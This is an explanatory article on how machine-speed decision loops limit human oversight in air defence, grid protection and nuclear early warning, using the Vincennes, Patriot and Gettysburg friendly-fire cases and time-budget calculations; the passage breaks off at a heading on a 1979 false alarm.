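# Human-speed and machine-speed decision loops in military and infrastructure control

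## How machine speed changes human oversight

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting through which a person, an organisation or a machine responds to events. In an air defence battery, the loop runs from a radar echo to the launch of an interceptor; in a power grid, from a surge of current to an open circuit breaker. Engineers automated some of these loops long ago, and sensors, networks and software have since taken over more of them, including parts of choosing what to attack. Many now run at machine speed, meaning the full loop ends before a person could understand what is happening and respond. Armed forces, utilities and regulators still assign people to supervise such systems. What those people can contribute depends mostly on how much time they have and whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.

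### The loop and the person's place in it

The military vocabulary goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). A side that completes its cycles faster acts before its opponent has grasped the situation. Boyd spoke of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about his ideas, but as late as 1989 he described four steps in a line. In June 1995 he drew the version that strategists now study. Orientation, the step in which a person works out what an observation means, is at the centre of that sketch and is shaped by the person's heritage and culture, according to the same website's *The OODA Loop and Lean*. Faster sensors and weapons shorten observing and acting, but they do little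 to speed up a person's orientation.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual definitions for three levels of human control over weapons, which also apply to other machines. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, so it falls under the second or third description. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US military's directive uses the term "autonomous weapon system" for both. A decision-support system only finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the formal decision to a person, who is therefore in the loop, at least nominally.

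In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should drop phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". He objects that nobody can say where a given loop begins and ends, and that the phrases set no minimum quality for the person's involvement, hide the human work done earlier in design and planning, and describe complex systems badly. His example is a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and steers. The driver is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop that manages speed and distance. The objection is sound, and the practical answer is to tie each phrase to one particular action. For example, an operator may be in the loop for switching a missile battery to automatic but out of the loop for every shot that follows.

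The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" also don't specify how much time a person has to intervene. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as effectively out of the loop if supervision is very limited, even if a supervisor can override it. The need for faster decisions pushes militaries towards less supervision. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli).

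### The time condition

A person can usefully decide about an action only if four times fit inside the decision window, which runs from the first usable warning to the last moment at which acting still helps:

*sensing time + link delay + human time + action time ≤ decision window*

Sensing time is how long the sensors and software take to turn the first sign into an alert. Link delay is the time it takes for data to reach the person and for the order to travel back. It is close to zero at a console wired to the machine, perhaps a second or more over a satellite, and unlimited if the radio link fails. Action time is the time between the order and its effect, such as an interceptor's flight time. Human time is how long the person takes to notice the alert, understand the situation behind it, check the alert against other evidence, and answer.

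In practice, a person gets only the time that the other steps leave. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 40 seconds before it must be intercepted. The software needs 8 seconds to establish a track, the communications link adds 1 second, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile, which leaves the person 16 seconds to decide. If the radar detects the missile 15 seconds later and the other times stay the same, the person has 1 second.

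The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already asks for proof that nuclear plant operators can act in time after a fire. Under its 2007 guidance on manual actions (NUREG-1852), a plant shows that operators can diagnose the need for an action, reach the equipment, perform the action and confirm the result before the harm occurs. The plant estimates the time available and the time needed, using a trial by a real crew to help estimate the latter, and compares the two. An action that passes this test is feasible, but the NRC treats reliability as a separate question. A reliable action needs extra time for problems the trial leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke or a colleague who copes badly with breathing apparatus, and for the crew to recover from a first mistake. If the crew cannot finish in time, the plant can reorganise the work or rely on fire barriers and automatic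 suppression. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, a related nuclear standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, gives time criteria for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic device must.

Much of the evidence on human response time comes from drivers who have to take back control of an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, De Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a phone or doing a visual task, when they had already done one takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. According to the summary in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), the same analysis found that drivers with a longer time budget generally took over later and did it better. Speed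 is therefore poor evidence that a person responded well. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers on the 2019 study, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have been much slower than the mean, and that collisions come from those outliers. A system that allows only the average time will give slower people too little time to respond.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy article by Jacqueline Viteznik, applies the driving results to weapons. Viteznik infers that people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that comprehension keeps improving up to about seven. She proposes at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack, with exceptions for defences against incoming munitions. The comparison is loose, as she partly concedes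 by calling driving an analogue. A driver sees the road directly, whereas a weapons operator sees symbols that software has assembled from sensors elsewhere. The operator may be able to take in a symbol in five seconds, but could hardly check in that time whether it is right.

Windows differ by many orders of magnitude. The values below are rough, and individual cases depart from them.

| Decision | Typical window | Can people undo the action? |
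|---|---|---|
| Grid relay disconnects a faulty line | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Usually: operators can reconnect the line |
| Ship fires at an incoming missile | Seconds, sometimes a minute or so | No, once the interceptor hits |
| Leaders respond to a nuclear warning | Minutes | An alert, yes; a missile launch, no |
| Officer approves a target that software has proposed | Minutes to hours, if the target stays in place | Only until the weapon strikes |
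| Staff plan a strike on a fixed site | Hours to days | Only until the weapon strikes |

The relay acts too fast for a person to be in the loop. No physical constraint prevents a thorough review of the planned strike. Target approval falls between the two, because the officer may have only seconds to decide even when the window is long.

### Too fast, or too many

Speed can defeat oversight when a single decision comes too quickly for people to review, as in the example of the ship. It can also do so when each decision allows time for thought, but decisions arrive faster than people can work through them.

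If a system produces 600 recommendations a day and each deserves 10 minutes of checking, the review takes 100 hours a day. Thirteen people working eight-hour shifts without breaks could just manage it. A single reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have 48 seconds per item. If that reviewer insisted on the full 10 minutes, they would check 48 items and leave 552 waiting, with another 600 due the next day. The organisation can hire reviewers, produce fewer recommendations, check only a sample, or allow less time per item. Allowing less time adds no visible expense to the budget, and the record will still contain a human approval for every item.

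Extra staff can help with a large volume of decisions, for example by dividing 600 files among thirteen reviewers. They cannot help in the same way with a single fast decision about a missile track, because officers cannot divide the work of understanding the track.

Industrial control room operators faced the volume problem decades before people reviewing target recommendations did. In July 1994, lightning upset the process at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff faced a barrage of alarms over the next five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Several operators failed to identify that liquid was building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms,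 or one every 4.8 seconds per operator if they shared the load evenly. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate beyond what an operator can effectively manage. The average at Milford Haven was about 125 per operator in ten minutes. An industry guide that Human Factors 101 cites recommends an average of no more than one in ten minutes.

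The operators at Milford Haven had hours to act, and the situation was recoverable until the vessel overfilled, but they had no attention to spare for the one development that mattered. Modern decision-support software offers the kind of ranking that would have helped them. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a drawback of such software for military staffs: when it ranks, frames and narrows the options before a person looks, the person keeps the authority to decide but judges only the options the software has presented.

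### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, which leads to wrong actions, or to miss what the machine does not flag, which leads to omissions. Experimenters have measured both kinds of error, and ARI holds that the bias grows as the time for a decision shrinks. That is plausible, since checking is the one step a person can skip without anyone noticing. In a 1972 study, however, operators let the computer assign most tasks when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. People under pressure may defer to a machine or override it, and either can be a mistake.

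*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants and cockpits, still frames most discussion of human oversight of automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the rare, difficult tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

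Automation then erodes the skills and knowledge that operators need for those tasks. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate, and cannot tell whether the fault or their own poor control is the cause. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Operators need time to get a sense of the plant's current state, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. An operator who has only been watching must act without that sense. But operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more than average skill. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

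Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so much of the time available for a decision has passed before the operator knows one is needed.

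Bainbridge's most important point about machine speed is that it limits what an operator can check. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and weigh more factors at once, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it follows its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. And if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator should overrule it when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring role "an impossible task". The computer could work at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, but that would give up some of the speed that justified using it.

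Bainbridge reasoned mainly from small early studies and experience in process control, and she did not measure how large these effects are. She did not conclude that people should be removed, and thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators get so little practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later paper that builds on hers, makes a stronger case for people. It argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a fault to control, although their procedures and automation would seldom work without people who adapt. This is a strong argument for human judgement where there is time to exercise it, but it does not solve the problem of a two-second window.

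### Actions that nobody can undo

Who should decide depends on whether an action can be reversed as well as on how fast it happens. If a relay wrongly disconnects a line, an operator can investigate and reconnect it, so the human decision has to fit into the period before the outage does lasting damage rather than the milliseconds before the disconnection. An interceptor's destruction of an airliner cannot be reversed, so all the human judgement has to come before the launch. That judgement can be made in the moment or well ahead of it through pre-authorised limits, which are bounds set by an accountable person within which the machine may act without further approval. Designers can also add an automatic stop, a rule that halts the system when set conditions occur, but it can prevent only harm that has not yet happened.

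Bainbridge sorted industrial failures by whether the process can be shut down and how quickly the failure unfolds. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she argued, the plant should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

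Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A ship's crew that holds fire to check a track may lose the ship, while a crew that fires may kill the passengers of an airliner, and the crew has only seconds to decide. A leader warned of a nuclear attack also risks irreversible harm by either waiting or acting, with minutes to decide and far more at stake. In a planned strike on a fixed building, a day's delay usually does little harm but the strike can't be undone, so speed is a poor reason to cut the review short.

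## Air defence and friendly fire

Air defence crews make some of the fastest decisions that armed forces still expect of people, and they cannot undo a hit. Since the 1980s, American crews have had systems that can run the entire decision loop, from radar detection to launch, with modes that leave more or less of it to people. Crews using these systems have mistakenly shot down a civilian airliner and several friendly aircraft. Official investigators had recorded sensor data as well as testimony, so they could often distinguish what the system measured from what the crew believed.

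### From detection to firing

Aegis, which runs the air defences of American cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system, follow much the same steps. A radar detects an object, and software joins successive echoes into a track with a position, altitude, speed and heading. To identify the track, both systems rely heavily on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender transmits a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Military aircraft send Mode II replies, and both civilian and military aircraft send Mode III replies. Mode IV and its successor, Mode 5, use encryption that only friendly forces can answer correctly, so a correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed or its pilot may have switched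 it off. Once the track has an identity, a person or a program applies the rules of engagement, picks a launcher and fires.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Automatic mode is close to all or nothing and gives the operator few chances to influence how the software conducts an engagement.

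Aegis has more levels of automation. The crew can carry out each engagement by hand, or let the software prepare one and wait for approval. They can also activate rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, under which the ship fires by itself at any track that meets set criteria, such as speed, altitude and heading. The crew exercises most of its judgement in setting these pre-authorised limits and deciding when to activate them. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on a naval website, describes a final automatic check in which Aegis sends an encrypted IFF challenge before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that answers correctly.

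Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that ships carry as a last defence, leaves people the least to do. In automatic mode it uses its own radars to search for targets, track them, fire and check whether it has destroyed them. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, so it selects targets by how they move. In manual mode the gun still finds and tracks the target but waits for an operator's permission to fire. At such short range the operator has a few seconds at most to decide, so the captain's main decision is whether to leave the gun in automatic mode.

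### The time budget for a sea-skimming missile

A missile that flies a few metres above the water stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly

*d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)*

where *d* is in kilometres and *h₁* and *h₂* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 includes an allowance for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards and so extends the horizon. For a radar at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, the horizon is about 28 km away. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 m/s it takes 31 seconds.

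The crew gets only part of this. Suppose the software needs 8 seconds to establish a track, the interceptor averages 600 m/s, and the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 km away. Suppose also that the crew needs 4 seconds to see that a first interceptor has missed and launch another.

| Missile speed | From horizon to ship | Left for the crew if the ship fires once | Left for the crew if the ship keeps time for a second shot |
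|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 seconds | 69 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | None |

A practised officer can look at altitude, heading and IFF and ask a colleague a question in 69 seconds. Fourteen seconds is enough to approve a recommendation but probably not to check it. The ship would have time for a second shot at the faster missile only if it launched its first interceptor as the missile crossed the horizon. That is about 8 seconds before the software has a track, so no choice of mode would allow a second shot. If Phalanx opens fire at 1.5 km, the slower missile is 5 seconds from the ship and the faster one less than 2.

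A navy can also gain more time by placing its radar higher. Raising the radar to 40 m moves the horizon out to about 35 km, which adds 8 seconds against the faster missile. A radar aircraft at 7,500 m has a horizon of about 365 km for the same target, a distance the missile would take nearly seven minutes to cover at 900 m/s. The aircraft still has to pick out the missile against the sea and get the warning to the ship over a working data link.

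### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, William Rogers, was in the loop and personally gave the order to fire. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat.

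Vincennes recorded its radar and IFF data on magnetic tape, and Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes what the tapes contain. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, explains how several of the mistakes came about. Together with the inquiry, these accounts allow a comparison.

| | On the record | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|
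| IFF | Mode III, the reply an airliner gives, throughout | Mode II as well, which suggested an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired | Descending, according to reports in the last half-minute |
| Speed | About 360 knots | 450 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 to 4 miles off its centre | Unusually far off the centre line for an airliner |
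| Schedule | A regular flight, 27 minutes late | No matching flight on the schedule |

The false Mode II reply probably came from another aircraft, perhaps an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had set his IFF console to accept replies from the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the target as it flew away unless he moved it by hand. A sailor checked the airline schedule, but the room was dark, he had to allow for a time-zone difference, and the flight was late.

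Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake. The investigators could not explain it. Cox attributes it to a change of track number. Rogers knew the airliner as track 4474, but Aegis had matched it with a track from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and renumbered it 4131. The software had given 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate data on the jet instead of the airliner, which would account for the false speed as well as the false altitude. It is less clear why three other people in the control room also believed that the airliner was descending, although the investigators doubted that they had all reached that view independently.

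Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed it climbing steadily, and he detected none of the emissions he would expect from an F-14. He pointed his missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but it did not respond. He told nobody what he had concluded because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own, although the Aegis radar data also supported his conclusion.

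Crowe argued that none of the errors was critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", heading for the ship from a military airfield and ignoring repeated warnings. His argument is fair to a captain who was in a gun battle with one of his guns jammed. But Carlson faced the same aircraft with less capable equipment and reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that accurate reports could have changed the outcome. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* made the same point about the inquiry, noting that the correct information was on Vincennes' own screens.

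The error arose in the interaction between the crew and the machine. The sensors measured correctly, but the IFF console and the renumbering made it easy for the crew to make mistakes, which they then passed on. Crowe found that Aegis had performed as designed, yet he recommended further work on its displays, including an indicator on the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) goes further and lists Vincennes among accidents partly caused by flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

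More time would probably have helped, because the aircraft would have kept climbing and somebody might have noticed. But Rogers had enough time before firing for the altitude error to be caught. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, and reading an altitude off a display takes a few seconds. Nobody was assigned to confirm such reports, a job Crowe thought a senior air defence officer should have done.

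Rogers had also reduced his own time to decide. By Cox's account, he took the ship 50 miles off its assigned station, turned back when ordered, then reversed course when his helicopter reported gunfire and followed the boats into Iranian waters. Crowe observed that operating close to an airfield cancels much of the benefit of a long-range radar. He attributed this to geography, but the ship's position was partly the captain's choice.

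### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the Patriot shootings, the false information came from the machine itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one. Patriot crews had a few minutes at most to decide. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for the Al Samoud, and the crew's time began only when the radar detected the missile.

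A battery fired at the Tornado because its software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to shoot in self-defence. The Tornado had no working identification friend or foe (IFF) system. British investigators thought that a crew with a view of the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

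Commanders then tried to put a person back into the process. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F-18. The safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and it depended on the officer remembering the mode of batteries that other people operated.

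The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Mode IV IFF had worked very poorly, a problem that earlier exercises had revealed, and that the links between Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". It also judged Patriot's largely automatic procedures a poor match for this war. The design suited heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

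Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. However, Hawley counts eleven engagements by Patriot as ballistic missile engagements, and two of them were the friendly aircraft. When real targets are this rare, even a very small error rate means that a large share of engagements are mistakes. An operator who has seen the system identify thousands of tracks correctly has little reason to doubt it when it classifies a track as a missile, even though doubt is most useful then.

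Hawley thought the shootings were predictable. In 1992, after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. The Army instead shortened training and assigned less experienced people to its crews. It taught drills by rote, which got soldiers certified but did not teach them to question a track. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

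An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His objection to blaming the officer is persuasive, but the board's finding still implies that a crew used to questioning the system could have stopped the missile in the seconds available.

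In both shootings, therefore, the error began in the machine, and weak communications links and poor training kept people from catching it. The crew that shot at the Tornado was isolated and had no good way to check the classification, so extra time alone would have done little to help. Extra time might have saved the F-18 if the officer had used it to ask which mode his batteries were in. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive and reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended running the batteries manually, setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, and avoiding batteries that operate on their own.

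### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 another Aegis crew, this time with faulty data, mistook friendly jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December, a few hours after the group had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier. One missile brought down a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. Another missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Against a real anti-ship cruise missile, flying low at about the speed of sound, a crew would have had about a minute to respond, as the table above shows.

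TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length from the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been failing for weeks and had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. The IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including old replies that stayed on the screen and Mode 5 replies that did not appear. The watch team did not know that IFF was not working. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. The Aviationist adds that the control room was changing shifts.

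The crew also knew little about what the rest of the group was doing. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and an oiler shortage had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Nobody from the ship helped plan that night's strikes, and the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return. Air Force Times reports that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and anyone who believed no friendly aircraft were still flying could easily mistake an unknown object heading toward the carrier for a missile.

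The IFF fault is especially serious if Aegis works as Station HYPO describes, holding fire only when it receives a correct encrypted reply. A failure that loses the reply would then disable this automatic stop without warning anyone. Station HYPO published its commentary before the investigation came out, so it cannot establish whether this happened on Gettysburg. But Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but then lists faults that are hard to reconcile with that claim.

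The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they found "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention the equipment. It attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough.

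This error began in the electronic links and in the links between the cruiser's crew and the rest of the group, and the crew then acted on it. An extra minute might have prevented the shot if the crew had used it to ask the carrier whether any jets were still in the air. Studying the same screen for longer would have changed little, because the team believed that the equipment was working.

The group also lost time after the first launch. At 11:25 p.m. Zulu time (UTC), the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Both launches were between 11:25 and 11:26. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. A quicker order might still have come too late for the second jet, but the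 delay left every other aircraft in the air at risk.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which an American official said that a Kuwaiti F-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the jets by mistake while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The US military had first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which might suggest an automated missile battery. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their identification friend or foe (IFF) systems on.

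*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service lists the three US F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have published the results of an inquiry. If the early report is right, the error began with a person fully in the loop, and the case is not evidence that automation failed. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say how long the pilot had to decide or whether more time would have helped.

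### When automatic fire makes sense

Automatic modes have had successes as well as friendly-fire shootdowns. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused casualties or damage to coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley writes that the mechanics of intercepting a ballistic missile are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly.

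The argument is strongest for saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more missiles at once than the crew can handle. In the earlier example, a crew had 14 seconds to decide about one fast missile. If eight cross the horizon together and one officer must approve each shot, that officer has less than two seconds per missile. More officers could divide up the missiles, but they would have to avoid firing at each other's targets. Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little may not let it act as freely as it must in such an attack.

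The decision to fire also depends on how many people each kind of mistake would kill. Suppose that failing to fire at a real attacker would kill *A* people and firing at a harmless aircraft would kill *B*. If the only aim is to minimise expected deaths, the crew should fire when the probability of a real attack exceeds *B* / (*A* + *B*). The MIT slides estimate that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, and a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If *A* is 1,000 and *B* is 10, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so this rule favours firing even when a real attack is unlikely.

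For Vincennes the numbers were very different, because a mistaken shot would kill the 290 people on board an airliner. A year earlier, an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark had killed 37 sailors. If an attack on Vincennes would have killed the same number, the threshold for firing is 89 per cent. It is still 42 per cent if the attack would have killed 400 people. The calculation leaves out the captain's duty to his crew and the special protection that civilians have in war. But it shows why the same readiness to fire can be sensible for a battery facing ballistic missiles and dangerous for a ship beneath an air corridor.

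A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the firing logic behind Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and one missed warhead could destroy a city, so the risk of not firing outweighed the risk of firing by mistake even more than it does for Patriot. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles reduces the danger to those aircraft, but it did not protect the F-18 crew, because the software had created a missile track where there was no missile.

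After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it did not fire at anything else either. Hawley points out that getting permission would often take longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, though Iraq fired no more of them. The Defense Science Board preferred to give operators more control over the battery's major actions, repair IFF and set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had taught crews to question the system but had not lengthened their training much, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

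## False alarms in nuclear early warning

A leader warned of a nuclear attack has minutes to respond and cannot recall a missile after launch. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported attacks that were not happening, and officers dismissed each report in time. Although these cases have become the standard evidence that a human in the loop prevents nuclear war, they support that claim less strongly than they seem to, because much of the information showing that the alarms were false came from independent sensors, and people had caused some of the alarms.

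### From a launch to a decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, described the American warning chain of the time. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. The two methods rely on different physical effects, so an event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four command posts.

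Officers could discuss a suspicious report at three levels. Duty officers held the first, a missile display conference. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders, and the third, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences on possible threats to North America, nearly two a week. Only four alarms reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third. One of the four involved two real Soviet test missiles that might have been heading for Alaska, Canada or Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, that conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that both missiles would land in Kamchatka.

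A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched missile would take less time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older radars about 15. One 1960s system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of submarine launches off the coast. The figures in the time budget below are illustrative, except for the 30-minute flight and the six minutes for assessment, which is roughly how long officers took in 1979.

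| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight time | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Officers assess the warning | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Aides reach and brief the president | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Left for the president to decide | 7 minutes | None: 13 minutes short |

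Robert Gates, a former White House official who later became defense secretary, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes. This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Missile submarines at sea could still retaliate later. Officers can also take some reversible steps, such as ordering bomber crews to start their engines.

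### November 1979: a test on the live display

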